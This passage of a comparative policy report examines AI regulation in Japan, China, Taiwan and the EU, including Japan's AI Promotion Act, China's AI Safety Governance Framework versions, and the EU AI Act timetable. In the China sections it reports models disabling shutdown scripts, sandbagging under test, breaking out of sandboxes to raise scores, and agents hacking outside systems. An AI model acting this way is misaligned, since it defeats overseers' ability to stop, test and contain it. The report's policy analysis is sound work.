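12. Environmental damage
13. Harmful relationships with chatbots
14. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could do all kinds of tasks as well as people) escaping human control

For the last of these, the entry under applicable laws is "none".

The claim that existing laws suffice is fairly strong for the middle of this list. The criminal code, for example, already covered a real case in which someone used generative AI to write a computer virus. Elsewhere on the list, existing laws fit poorly. For a person who dies by suicide after becoming absorbed in conversations with an AI, the table cites the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures, a public policy framework that places few obligations on a chatbot's maker.

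The panel did not really make the claim about catastrophic risk. It left CBRN weapons and other security matters to the ministries concerned. It also warned that large groups of connected AI systems might one day behave unexpectedly and throw all of society into confusion. If that happened, it said, the government should reinterpret the existing rules and consider new ones if those failed. Officials had therefore recognised the risk of losing control of AI and the lack of a law against it, but decided to wait before making new rules.

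The cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2025), the text that went to ministers, covers the risks in a single paragraph. It lists technical risks first (misjudgement and hallucination), then social risks (discrimination, crime, excessive dependence, violations of privacy and copyright, environmental damage, disinformation, and worries about jobs and the economy), and finally cyberattacks, as a security risk.

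| Danger | Interim report, February 2025 | Act, May 2025 | First Basic Plan, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Last of 14 risks, with no applicable law | Not named | Not named |
| CBRN weapons | Named, but left to security ministries | Not named | Not named |
| Copyright infringement | Second of 14 risks, but left to other bodies | Named | Named |
| Disinformation | Named | Not named | Named |
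| Slow adoption | A threat to competitiveness | Not named, but the Act promotes use | The main problem |

So the policy documents left out loss of control and weapons, which the earlier analysis had covered. The first plan does promise support for technology to "control" AI, but its footnote gives watermarks and tools for spotting fakes as examples.

### Is the greater danger falling behind?

The subtitle of Japan's first basic plan on AI promises "Japan's revival" through trustworthy AI, and one heading announces a counteroffensive. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) reports that Japan has fallen behind even countries with smaller economies and that the gap is widening every year. The plan aims to make Japan the country where AI is easiest to develop and use.

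The interim panel cited a government survey in which 9.1 percent of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 56.3 percent in China, 46.3 percent in the United States and 34.6 percent in Germany. Among companies, the share was 46.8 percent in Japan and 72.7 percent in Germany. Officials also worry about what Japan pays foreigners for digital services. Tsuruoka (2025), an industry ministry official, opened the talk *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* at an AI safety symposium with the "digital deficit" of 6.7 trillion yen in 2024, and expected it to grow if Japan depended entirely on foreign AI.

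The panel therefore argued against strict rules. It thought Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new regulation might make them hesitate more than necessary over research and new services. It also saw a "danger" (*kikensei*) that excessive regulation would do lasting damage to competitiveness. It argued that the law should be used only where companies' voluntary efforts could not be expected to work, and that even a duty without a penalty would have some effect.

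This argument has two problems. First, Japan fell behind while it had no AI law, so regulation can't have been the cause, although it could still make things worse. Second, the panel itself noted that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI that people use in Japan. It wanted the law to cover them explicitly, but the conscientiousness of Japanese firms is no reason to expect American firms to follow guidance they could ignore.

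Public opinion did not obviously favour light regulation. The panel cited a survey of 17 countries by the consultancy KPMG, in which 77 percent of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation. Only 13 percent thought current rules made it safe to use, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The government treated this worry largely as an obstacle to adoption. The Cabinet Office's summary of the Act gives two reasons for the law: Japan is behind in AI, and many people are anxious about it. The first plan calls for the government to dispel people's anxiety so that they will try using AI.

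### When the decision was made

Japan might have passed a law with penalties. In February 2024, four lawyers and a law professor working with the governing Liberal Democratic Party wrote *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), a draft on legal governance of AI. They observed that Europe, the United States and China were moving to regulate frontier models, and asked whether Japan needed to do the same. Three of the five later sat on the bodies that wrote the interim report. In *Japan Shifting AI Strategy*, Habuka (2025) recalls that significant new regulation seemed imminent across the major developed economies in early 2024, and treats the interim report as a change of course.

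President Trump's revocation of President Biden's order on AI cannot explain the Japanese panel's draft. The panel published it on 26 December 2024, and Trump did not revoke the order, which included reporting duties for the largest models, until 20 January 2025. His election in November may have influenced the draft.

The public had until 23 January to comment on the draft. That month the Cabinet Office was already explaining a bill to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills before they go to the cabinet. The Cabinet Office's briefing for the bureau (2025) covers the purpose, definitions, principles and responsibilities in the same order as the first ten articles of the final Act, so the comments are unlikely to have changed the law's basic design much. At the panel's February meeting, the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, called the aim of being the world's most "AI-friendly"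 country unshakeable, according to minutes from 内閣府 (the Cabinet Office).

### Newspapers, artists and the opposition

The consultation drew 4,557 comments, of which 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals, according to the secretariat's summary (2025). The 38 organisations that replied included the newspaper association, the record industry, the music copyright society JASRAC and an association of anime workers.

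Most of these groups were already in a dispute over training data. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has let developers copy works to train AI without permission, unless they intend people to enjoy the copied works or the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. In August 2023, associations of newspapers, magazines, book publishers and photographers jointly complained that this did not protect them enough. The Agency for Cultural Affairs tried to clarify the exception in March 2024 but did not change the article. Training a model to imitate a particular manga character, for example, is much harder to defend under the exception than training it on pictures in general.

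In August 2025 the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun sued Perplexity, an American company whose AI answers questions from web pages, for copying its articles. The Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun followed with their own lawsuits. These cases are mostly about using current articles in answers, which competes with a newspaper more directly than training AI on them does.

The AI Promotion Act does not settle the copyright dispute. It names copyright infringement as a harm but gives copyright owners no new rights and does not require developers to disclose their training data. The interim panel had left copyright to other bodies, so Japan's loudest dispute about AI put little pressure on the one law that might have included penalties. The first plan promised transparency, advice for rights holders and help getting them paid.

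Lawyers' opinions are harder to separate from the government's. Fukuoka (2025), who had sat on the study group, wrote in *AI新法を読み解く* that the bill was short but important because it set out Japan's attitude to AI. In the Diet, the Constitutional Democrats, then the largest opposition party, voted for the Act and the Communists voted against it. Both houses attached non-binding resolutions with further requests. After the law passed, the Yomiuri made a sharper complaint, that the government was making light of misuse.

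### Commitments abroad

Japan's law hardly mentions the most advanced AI models, but Japan had already been leading an international effort on them. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced principles for everyone involved in AI and a code of conduct for developers of these models. Under the code, developers should assess and reduce risks before and after release. The risks it lists include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. By May 2024, 49 countries and regions had joined a group supporting the process.

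This is consistent, because the code is voluntary too. Article 13 of the Act requires the government to write guidelines in the spirit of international norms, and the interim panel had the Hiroshima documents in mind. Japan thus made much the same voluntary requests of frontier developers at home and abroad. It also had a commercial reason to want common standards, which would make it easier for Japanese companies to sell abroad.

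The AI Safety Institute, which Japan set up in February 2024 after Britain and the United States had founded theirs, was supposed to provide the expertise. It develops methods for testing models and writes guidance, but has no authority to make a company hand over a model. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that the first plan was to double the institute's staff immediately. The benchmark was the British institute, which had more than 200 people. So the government was willing to fund more expertise on AI risks before giving any agency the power to control them.

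### How hacking models changed the question

The AI headquarters adopted the guidelines under Article 13 on 19 December 2025. At the same meeting Prime Minister Takaichi ordered a fuller Basic Plan by the summer, with investment targets, institutional reform, training and a data strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's discussion paper of April 2026. At that point the revision was aimed mainly at growth. In May 2026 the governing party still wanted to move the debate away from how strict regulation should be, and a chapter of its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (自民党, 2026) proposes moving from "the strength of regulation" to "the design of trust".

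By the middle of the year, security had become much more prominent. The draft of the second plan, *人工知能基本計画（案）～日本ＡＸ、より強く、より豊かに～* (2026), warns that AI agents might find weaknesses in a system and then plan, carry out and correct an attack by themselves. It adds countering terrorism with CBRN materials or explosives to the tasks of the police, and it adds large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions to the technical risks. A cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield includes warnings to operators of vital infrastructure, early measures in finance, and the use of powerful AI to look for weaknesses in important government systems. The Safety Institute is to assess how well models can hack.

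The second draft also promises continual review of the AI Promotion Act. Its main subject is still growth, and it envisages 23.1 trillion yen of public and private investment by fiscal 2040 in "vertical AI", meaning systems specialised for one industry. For performers, it plans guidelines on the unauthorised use of their voices and possibly a change to unfair competition law.

A Cabinet Office working group began discussing the Act on 28 October. Its outline of 18 November, which 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) describes, would require providers of powerful AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, make recommendations and issue orders. The penalties would be "indirect", meaning a company would face punishment for failing to report or defying an order, but not for developing a dangerous model or neglecting a safeguard.

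The outline covers only cyberattacks, terrorism and unexpected behaviour by AI that could seriously disrupt society. Copyright, bias and the other problems on the 2025 list remain under existing laws. If an AI agent broke into a Japanese government website, as one did in Australia, its maker would have to report serious harm and could no longer ignore questions without penalty. The break-in itself would still carry no penalty under this law. The rules apply to providers of AI services, so it is unclear whether they would cover an agent that a company ran only internally.

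The working group's reasons for acting included growing worries about all three dangers since the start of 2026 and the duties that California and the EU already imposed on developers. It also recorded that some companies, which it did not name, had refused to cooperate with a government investigation under Article 16. That refusal is the most direct evidence against the 2025 theory, which relied on cooperation. The group mentioned no Japanese disaster, so a focusing event at home seems a poor explanation. Policy diffusion fits better, since officials compared the thresholds and fines in the EU and American states before choosing their own.

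Companies disagreed about how far regulation should go. At the meeting on 11 November, Anthropic's Japanese branch called voluntary measures "insufficient" and supported binding rules for frontier developers. It suggested that reports under the Hiroshima process should count towards the new legal duty. Google opposed any obligations before release and wanted incident reports only for actual serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted the same rules for foreign providers so that the burden would not fall on domestic ones alone.

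On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill along these lines. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) presented it as a response to cyberattacks. Two days later *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that cited Japan's Kyodo agency, put AI going out of control in its headline. The working group's outline includes both dangers, but Chinese and English readers would probably have formed different ideas of what Japan feared.

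The industrial aim remains. The working group wrote that regulating the development or use of AI as such was "not appropriate" and that the policy of promoting it did not need to change. It would consider exempting specialised services with little risk, and was wary of placing the same duties on companies that merely build another firm's model into their products. Japan hopes to do well in both kinds of business. Jiji Press understood the new duties to be aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic, so penalties in this form would probably cost Japanese industry little. The working group had not yet decided how powerful a model must be to fall under the law, or how large the penalties should be.

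## How do Chinese-language debates treat loss of control?

Chinese officials put loss of control last on their list of AI risks in September 2024, but they have given it more space every year since. Japanese officials also put it last, in February 2025, and then left it out of their national plan. China's September 2026 document describes models that disabled the script meant to switch them off. No Chinese law specifically punishes a company for building such a model, and foreign observers disagree about why Beijing talks about the danger.

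### Who takes part in the debate

The Communist Party directs China's news media and can order editors and platforms to remove what it dislikes. The volume of coverage therefore shows what the state wants people to read more than what they think. Coverage of the newest safety framework is typical, with four articles carrying three texts from two state bodies. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), on the state news agency Xinhua's website, reproduces a notice from the WeChat account of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) and 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) both come from the app of the state broadcaster CCTV. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), on a site for Chinese readers in Canada, is a longer version of the CCTV interview published by 杭州网.

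Official texts are still informative, because companies and lower officials treat them as signals of what is coming. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in the CCTV interview that the framework isn't a mandatory law, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company, so the company should measure itself against it first.

Experts can disagree in public, but mostly about how to handle a danger and seldom about whether the party should be in charge. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, Su and Jia (2025) argue that comparing AI with nuclear technology misleads policymakers, because the two differ in nature and in how they do harm, and because the cold war picture leaves out every country except the United States and China. Weng (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, does make a nuclear comparison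 in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*. Weng uses an AI "Chernobyl accident" as a metaphor for the worst case and wants safety thresholds and backup systems in place before it happens.

Other scholars worry more about people misusing AI than about the AI itself. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (CISS, 2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, covers AI misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. It followed talks in Munich that February with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and a Swiss mediation group. At Fudan University, Yang and colleagues (2026) used "the age of superintelligence" in the title of a July report on risk and ethics, two months before Trump applied the word "superintelligence" to AI in general.

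Company leaders have also joined the debate. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) refers to warnings from Eric Xu of Huawei and Liang Wenfeng of the AI company DeepSeek. It also refers to an incident in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, breached its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

Ordinary users can influence policy too, at least when they are angry with a company. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps gave riders less and less time for each order, and the article spread nationwide. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require platforms to protect such workers when software sets their orders, pay and hours. But the article criticised private companies, and one that blamed the police for their use of AI would have been much harder to publish.

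### The framework of 2024 and its successors

The main official account of AI risk is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, publishes it under the CAC's guidance. Version 1.0 (2024) lists dangers and pairs them with countermeasures. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) and *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describe in detail what changed in Version 2.0.

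| Danger | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Last of the "ethical risks": AI may gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control | Much the same scenario after a sudden leap in intelligence, plus a new principle of preventing it, with emergency stops |
| Weapons misuse | AI may help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Adds that training data may contain such knowledge and that AI search tools may help terrorists find more |
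| Content | False information, threats to "ideological security", "cognitive warfare" | Keeps the focus on content, with labelling and tracing of AI output |
| Fraud | No heading of its own; mentions phishing and fakes that fool face or voice checks | Adds criminals who turn open models into "malicious models", and tools to detect deepfakes in legal evidence |
| Social effects | One vague sentence on changing views of employment, fertility and education, and others on discrimination and inequality | A new category that includes falling demand for labour, emotional dependence on chatbots, and pressure on electricity, land and water |

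The treatment of loss of control changed more between 2024 and 2025 than the wording of the scenario suggests. The 2024 version presented it as a remote possibility, after a long list of more ordinary problems. In the 2025 version, an appendix on trustworthy AI began with human control and required people to keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations it proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new principle was a guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the whole revision a "major leap". Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website, however, so it is better evidence of how the regulator wanted people to read the text than of what independent experts thought.

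Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious". According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Korea's list of ten areas is based much less on how capable a system is.

Searching these documents for *shikong*, the Chinese term for loss of control, would exaggerate the concern about machines escaping their makers, because it is an everyday word that also describes a skidding car. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI. It distinguished two senses, one in which a thing stops working according to rules or people's wishes, and another in which people lose the ability to operate and manage it. The term also covers cases that don't require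 an AI to resist anyone. The 2024 framework uses it for a failing self-driving system, and the 2025 version uses it for weapons knowledge that reaches terrorists.

### What changed in 2026?

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, moves much of the danger from the future into the present. "Behaviour that departs from expectations" is now fourth on the risk list, in a group of model defects that starts with hallucination. To complete a task, a model may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse an instruction.

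A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models did not stop when told to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Another broke out of isolation and into a real outside system while trying to raise its test score.

The framework names no company, but the last example closely resembles a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent on a cybersecurity exercise got around its restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A UN scientific panel reviewed the case in September. 青州广电's *面对AI"越界" 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), from a local broadcaster in Shandong province, used the review to present the American agent's breach as a problem for countries to solve together.

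The new framework treats AI agents as a separate risk and covers them in a long appendix. It warns, for example, that an agent with a legitimate task might decide by itself to attack a computer system. Wen told CCTV that agents received this attention because of a leap in ability since late 2025, when models went from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The preface says AI already shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, and calls for vigilance over whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control.

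The framework also calls for research into international norms on "catastrophic risks". It does not propose stopping development, since the same paragraph makes the innovative development of AI the "first priority".

Most Chinese readers will have met a milder version, because they read the news coverage rather than the framework itself. 新华网's notice contains a promise of "safe and controllable" AI but no mention of catastrophe or models that resist shutdown. In 央广网's report, a CAC official worries about contaminated training data, hidden weaknesses in open-source software and poor protection of personal information. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. That description fits the news coverage better than the framework's preface.

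### Which rules can a company break?

Companies are not legally required to follow the framework. China's binding rules on AI mostly cover the content people see on screens.

The Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied since August 2023. Companies that offer such services to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion, endangers national security, or spreads terrorism, obscenity or harmful falsehoods. They must also avoid discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC.

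A technical document that TC260 published in February 2024 indicates what companies test for. It asks for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and lists 31 risks, none of which is a model escaping control. The first group of risks covers political and other forbidden content, and the rest cover discrimination, commercial wrongs, violations of individual rights and unreliable answers.

The labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put a visible or audible mark on AI-generated material that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about suspected fakes. A provider may omit the visible mark if a user asks and accepts responsibility, but must then keep a record for at least six months. Unlike Korea's Act, the rules also require people who post the material to declare that AI made it. This addresses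 disinformation and some face-swap fraud, though people who commit fraud on video calls are unlikely to comply.

Human-like companions raise a different problem, because users may become dependent on them even though they know they are talking to a machine. In its December 2025 draft rules, the CAC proposed that companies interrupt users after two hours without a break, provide a special mode for minors, and have a person take over when a user talks about suicide. The draft also barred companies from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. In this framing, the harm is psychological and already present, and the provider is responsible for it.

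In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued opinions on the use and development of AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* calls them the first systematic Chinese treatment of the subject. One aim, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), is for users to keep the authority to decide what an agent does. Opinions of this kind direct policy but carry no fines.

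No binding rule deals specifically with catastrophic risk. The closest is the Cybersecurity Law's article on AI, in force since January 2026, which commits the state to improving risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. The same sentence also commits it to supporting algorithms, training data and computing power. The article places no specific duty on developers of frontier models.

If a Chinese company's internal agent broke into a government website, as OpenAI's did in Australia, the generative AI measures would not apply, because they exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public. Hacking is illegal under other laws, but the rules on cyber incidents put the duty to report on the victim, much as the Five Eyes statement put the duty to defend on whoever runs the system. The website's operator might have to report the break-in within hours, while the developer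 would have no AI-specific duty to report what its agent had done.

Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese frameworks to turn into binding standards faster than American ones, and there is some evidence for this. TC260 drafted a plan for AI safety standards four months after the first framework, and began looking for organisations to help write a standard on risk levels ten days after the second. But by the time Sheehan and Singer wrote, the standards that had come into force were the ones on labelling. The parts about content have moved fastest, and Sheehan and Singer see control over politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules.

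### Agents everywhere and too few chips

The government also wants AI to be widely used. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI Plus programme to spread the technology through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It wants agents and smart devices to reach an adoption rate of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. These targets cover the agents that the 2026 framework raises concerns about.

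Officials deal with this by presenting safety as part of growth. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, describes development as a flywheel that needs a "safety core". Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the new framework, told CCTV that regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) give innovators room to make and correct mistakes. Wen proposed stricter measures where risk is high and looser ones where it is low. That approach is sensible for a faulty customer-service bot, but less reassuring when nobody knows how dangerous an agent is until it has escaped human control.

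China's dependence on foreign chips directly affects the risk list. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the 2024 framework includes the danger that "certain countries" will disrupt supplies of chips, software and tools. The 2026 version adds services. The framework doesn't explain the addition, but the reason may be that the US government had cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that June.

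The Chinese word *anquan* covers security of supply as well as safety from accidents, so it easily includes a shortage of chips, which an English-speaking researcher would hardly call an AI safety risk. The word makes it easy to combine the two concerns, but American export controls supplied the motive. The controls allow a foreign government to be blamed for the risk and domestic production to be presented as the remedy. They also make any slowdown look like a trap for the country that is behind. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing.

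### Does Beijing mean it?

People who think the official worry is sincere can point to the framework's audience. TC260 released all three versions at a domestic event, China's annual cybersecurity week. Sheehan and Singer note that in 2025 China went to the UN a week later with a different initiative, on spreading AI through the economy, and they conclude that the framework's main readers are Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The growing technical detail also suggests the worry is sincere, because a government that only wanted to look responsible would not need to include a box about shutdown scripts. President Xi Jinping has also voiced concern. In April 2025 he told the party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, a list the 2026 framework repeats almost word for word.

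There is also a good case that the talk of loss of control is diplomacy. The first framework's stated purpose was to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and every version has come with an official English text. In its statement on version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC looked forward to cooperation under multilateral mechanisms and to sharing the benefits of AI worldwide. The 2026 version promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

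The framework's criticism of closed models is convenient too. It says that their makers set the safety rules alone and that outsiders can hardly check them, which describes the leading American companies well. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers promote open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect them. But the framework also acknowledges that people can strip the safeguards from open models and that nobody can then repair every copy, which suggests that it isn't purely promotional.

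The most suspicious reading is that "human control" means control by the party. Sheehan and Singer come close to this reading when they write of AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". The CAC, which guides the framework, is also the country's internet censor. The 2026 text gives "illegal information" as the bad result of attacks that get a model past its guardrails, and it lists damage to the model's "values alignment" among the harms of poor training data. Under the binding rules, the values a model should have include socialist ones. A company could therefore improve its model's alignment, in this sense, by making it refuse more political questions.

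Censorship can't explain everything, though, because a model that underperforms in a test or attacks a server to raise its score doesn't break any political taboo. Diplomacy doesn't explain why the CAC needs a domestic yardstick for agents, either. Most likely, the engineers and lawyers who write the frameworks are worried, while the leaders who would have to approve penalties have so far been willing to impose them mainly over content. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both words and practice, and the 2026 framework still calls development the first priority.

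The censorship system might even be useful, because Chinese companies already submit public services for assessment before launch and the CAC could add tests for deception or self-copying. It would still have to extend the assessments to models that companies use only internally.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

In Washington on 24 September 2026, Xi stressed that AI must stay under human control. Electronic Times' *美·中 AI 규제 온도차…트럼프 '현상유지' 시진핑 '인간통제'* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's position on AI regulation. Before the meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the matter as it was, that China felt the same, and that America's safeguard was the Department of Justice.

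These accounts are compatible, though they sound opposed. Xi could favour human control without proposing a limit on training or a new inspection, and Trump could agree with the phrase without changing anything. The two governments did set up a dialogue and a channel for incidents, though each used its own preferred names for them.

They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but did not explain what these were. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. A guardrail suggests a specific limit, while human control is a principle that each government can apply at home as it likes. Perhaps each side was describing the same conversation in its preferred terms.

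The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more definite, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Two years earlier, after Xi met President Joe Biden in Peru, both governments said in their written accounts that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers far more decisions, and Beijing has not confirmed it.

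### The same words in Taiwan

Taiwan offers a rare comparison because its people debate AI in Chinese but under a democratic government with a free press. Some terms differ. "Artificial intelligence" is *rengong zhihui* in Taiwan and *rengong zhineng* on the mainland, and Taiwanese often use a separate word, *zi'an*, for information security. But both use *shikong* for loss of control and *anquan* for safety. If using the same words led to similar laws, Taiwan and the mainland should regulate similar dangers.

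Taiwan's legislature passed its AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Act sets out seven principles, including privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and human autonomy. The government must avoid uses of AI that harm people's lives, freedom or property, or that harm social order, national security or the environment. It must also avoid uses that break the law through bias, discrimination, false advertising or misleading information. The digital ministry develops a system for classifying risks that follows international practice, and other ministries write rules for their own fields. Officials have two years to bring existing laws into line with the Act.

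Like the first Japanese law, it is mostly a set of instructions to the government. It contains no fines for AI companies, no compute threshold and no duty to report a model that misbehaves. Its rules on responsibility largely exempt research done before a product reaches the market. It includes human oversight as a principle, but does not list AI that resists oversight among its named risks.

Taiwan and China differ on content, as their political systems would suggest. Both worry about false information and describe it in nearly the same terms, but Taiwan's Act has nothing like "ideological security" or socialist values, and the threat its officials usually have in mind is Beijing. Taiwan banned government agencies from using DeepSeek in early 2025, and that November its National Security Bureau warned the public that five Chinese AI apps collected too much data and gave politically slanted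 answers. Taiwanese authorities may call an answer propaganda when the CAC requires chatbots to give it.

The two are closer on loss of control. Neither has a binding rule against it, so censorship can't be the general reason such rules are missing. A more obvious common factor is that both want to develop their AI industries. Taiwan's government plans ten large AI projects, including computing centres and robotics, and hopes they will produce NT$15 trillion of output by 2040. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, earns more as American companies train bigger models. The pride Kung found in Taiwanese newspapers about Taiwan's place in the supply chain therefore has a solid basis.

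This is only one comparison, and Taiwan's reliance on American protection and its borrowing of foreign risk categories could also explain much of the Act. Still, chips show how little a shared language does to align policy. The mainland framework lists a cut in chip supply as an AI risk, and Taiwan contributes to that risk. It follows American restrictions and in June 2025 added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to its own export control list.

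## How do national debates in Europe differ under one EU law?

The European Union has 27 countries, 24 official languages and one AI Act, roughly the reverse of Taiwan and mainland China, which share a language but have different laws. A national debate about AI can affect the Act only through what the government asks for in Brussels or what it adds at home, and in France, Germany, Italy and Spain these two often differ.

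### Two ideas of risk

The Act regulates most AI by how people use it. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, describes four levels: banned practices, high-risk uses, uses that require transparency (a chatbot's provider must make clear that the chatbot is a machine), and everything else, which the Act does not regulate.

The German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *High-risk AI systems* that AI can be high-risk in two ways. It may be, or be a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or people may use it in one of eight listed areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections. Annex III of the Act lists specific uses in these areas, including filtering job applications, scoring borrowers, pricing life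 insurance and ranking emergency calls.

The hiring software from Seoul would be on this list too. In Korea it is generally not classed as high-impact if a manager makes the final decision after a proper review. The EU has exceptions for minor preparatory tasks, but none for a system that profiles people, regardless of who makes the final decision. The software's maker would have to manage risks, check the training data, keep records and design the software so that a person can overrule it.

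The second idea of risk was missing from the Commission's 2021 proposal. It concerns general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and depends on what a model can do. Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to test it, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

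The possible systemic risks listed in Recital 110 include weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves and problems of control, but also discrimination and disinformation, so the list mixes catastrophic risk with near-term harm, as Korea's does. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 is more specific. According to CSET, companies that follow it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. European regulation therefore clearly includes loss of control, but the requirement to assess it is in a code that companies can decline to sign if they show compliance some other way.

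These duties might not cover an internal agent like the one that broke into the Australian portal, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research or development before release. But the provider of a released model must consider risks from that model's development, so a regulator could argue that the duties still apply.

### What applies in December 2026

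*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026, a few days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

| Rules | Original start | Start under the Omnibus | In application? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight bans, for example on social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
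| Notices about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Yes |
| Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

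General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The new ban makes the Act stricter by prohibiting the sale of tools for making realistic intimate pictures of an identifiable person without consent. It also covers a general image generator that foreseeably produces such pictures, if its provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Korea's Act would have required the maker of such a tool only to add a watermark. The EU Act still doesn't apply to a schoolboy who uses such a tool privately, though he may be committing a crime under national law.

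Other changes made the Act less strict. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must take measures to support this. A component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. Machinery moved out of the main high-risk regime, although the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

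### The three-country paper

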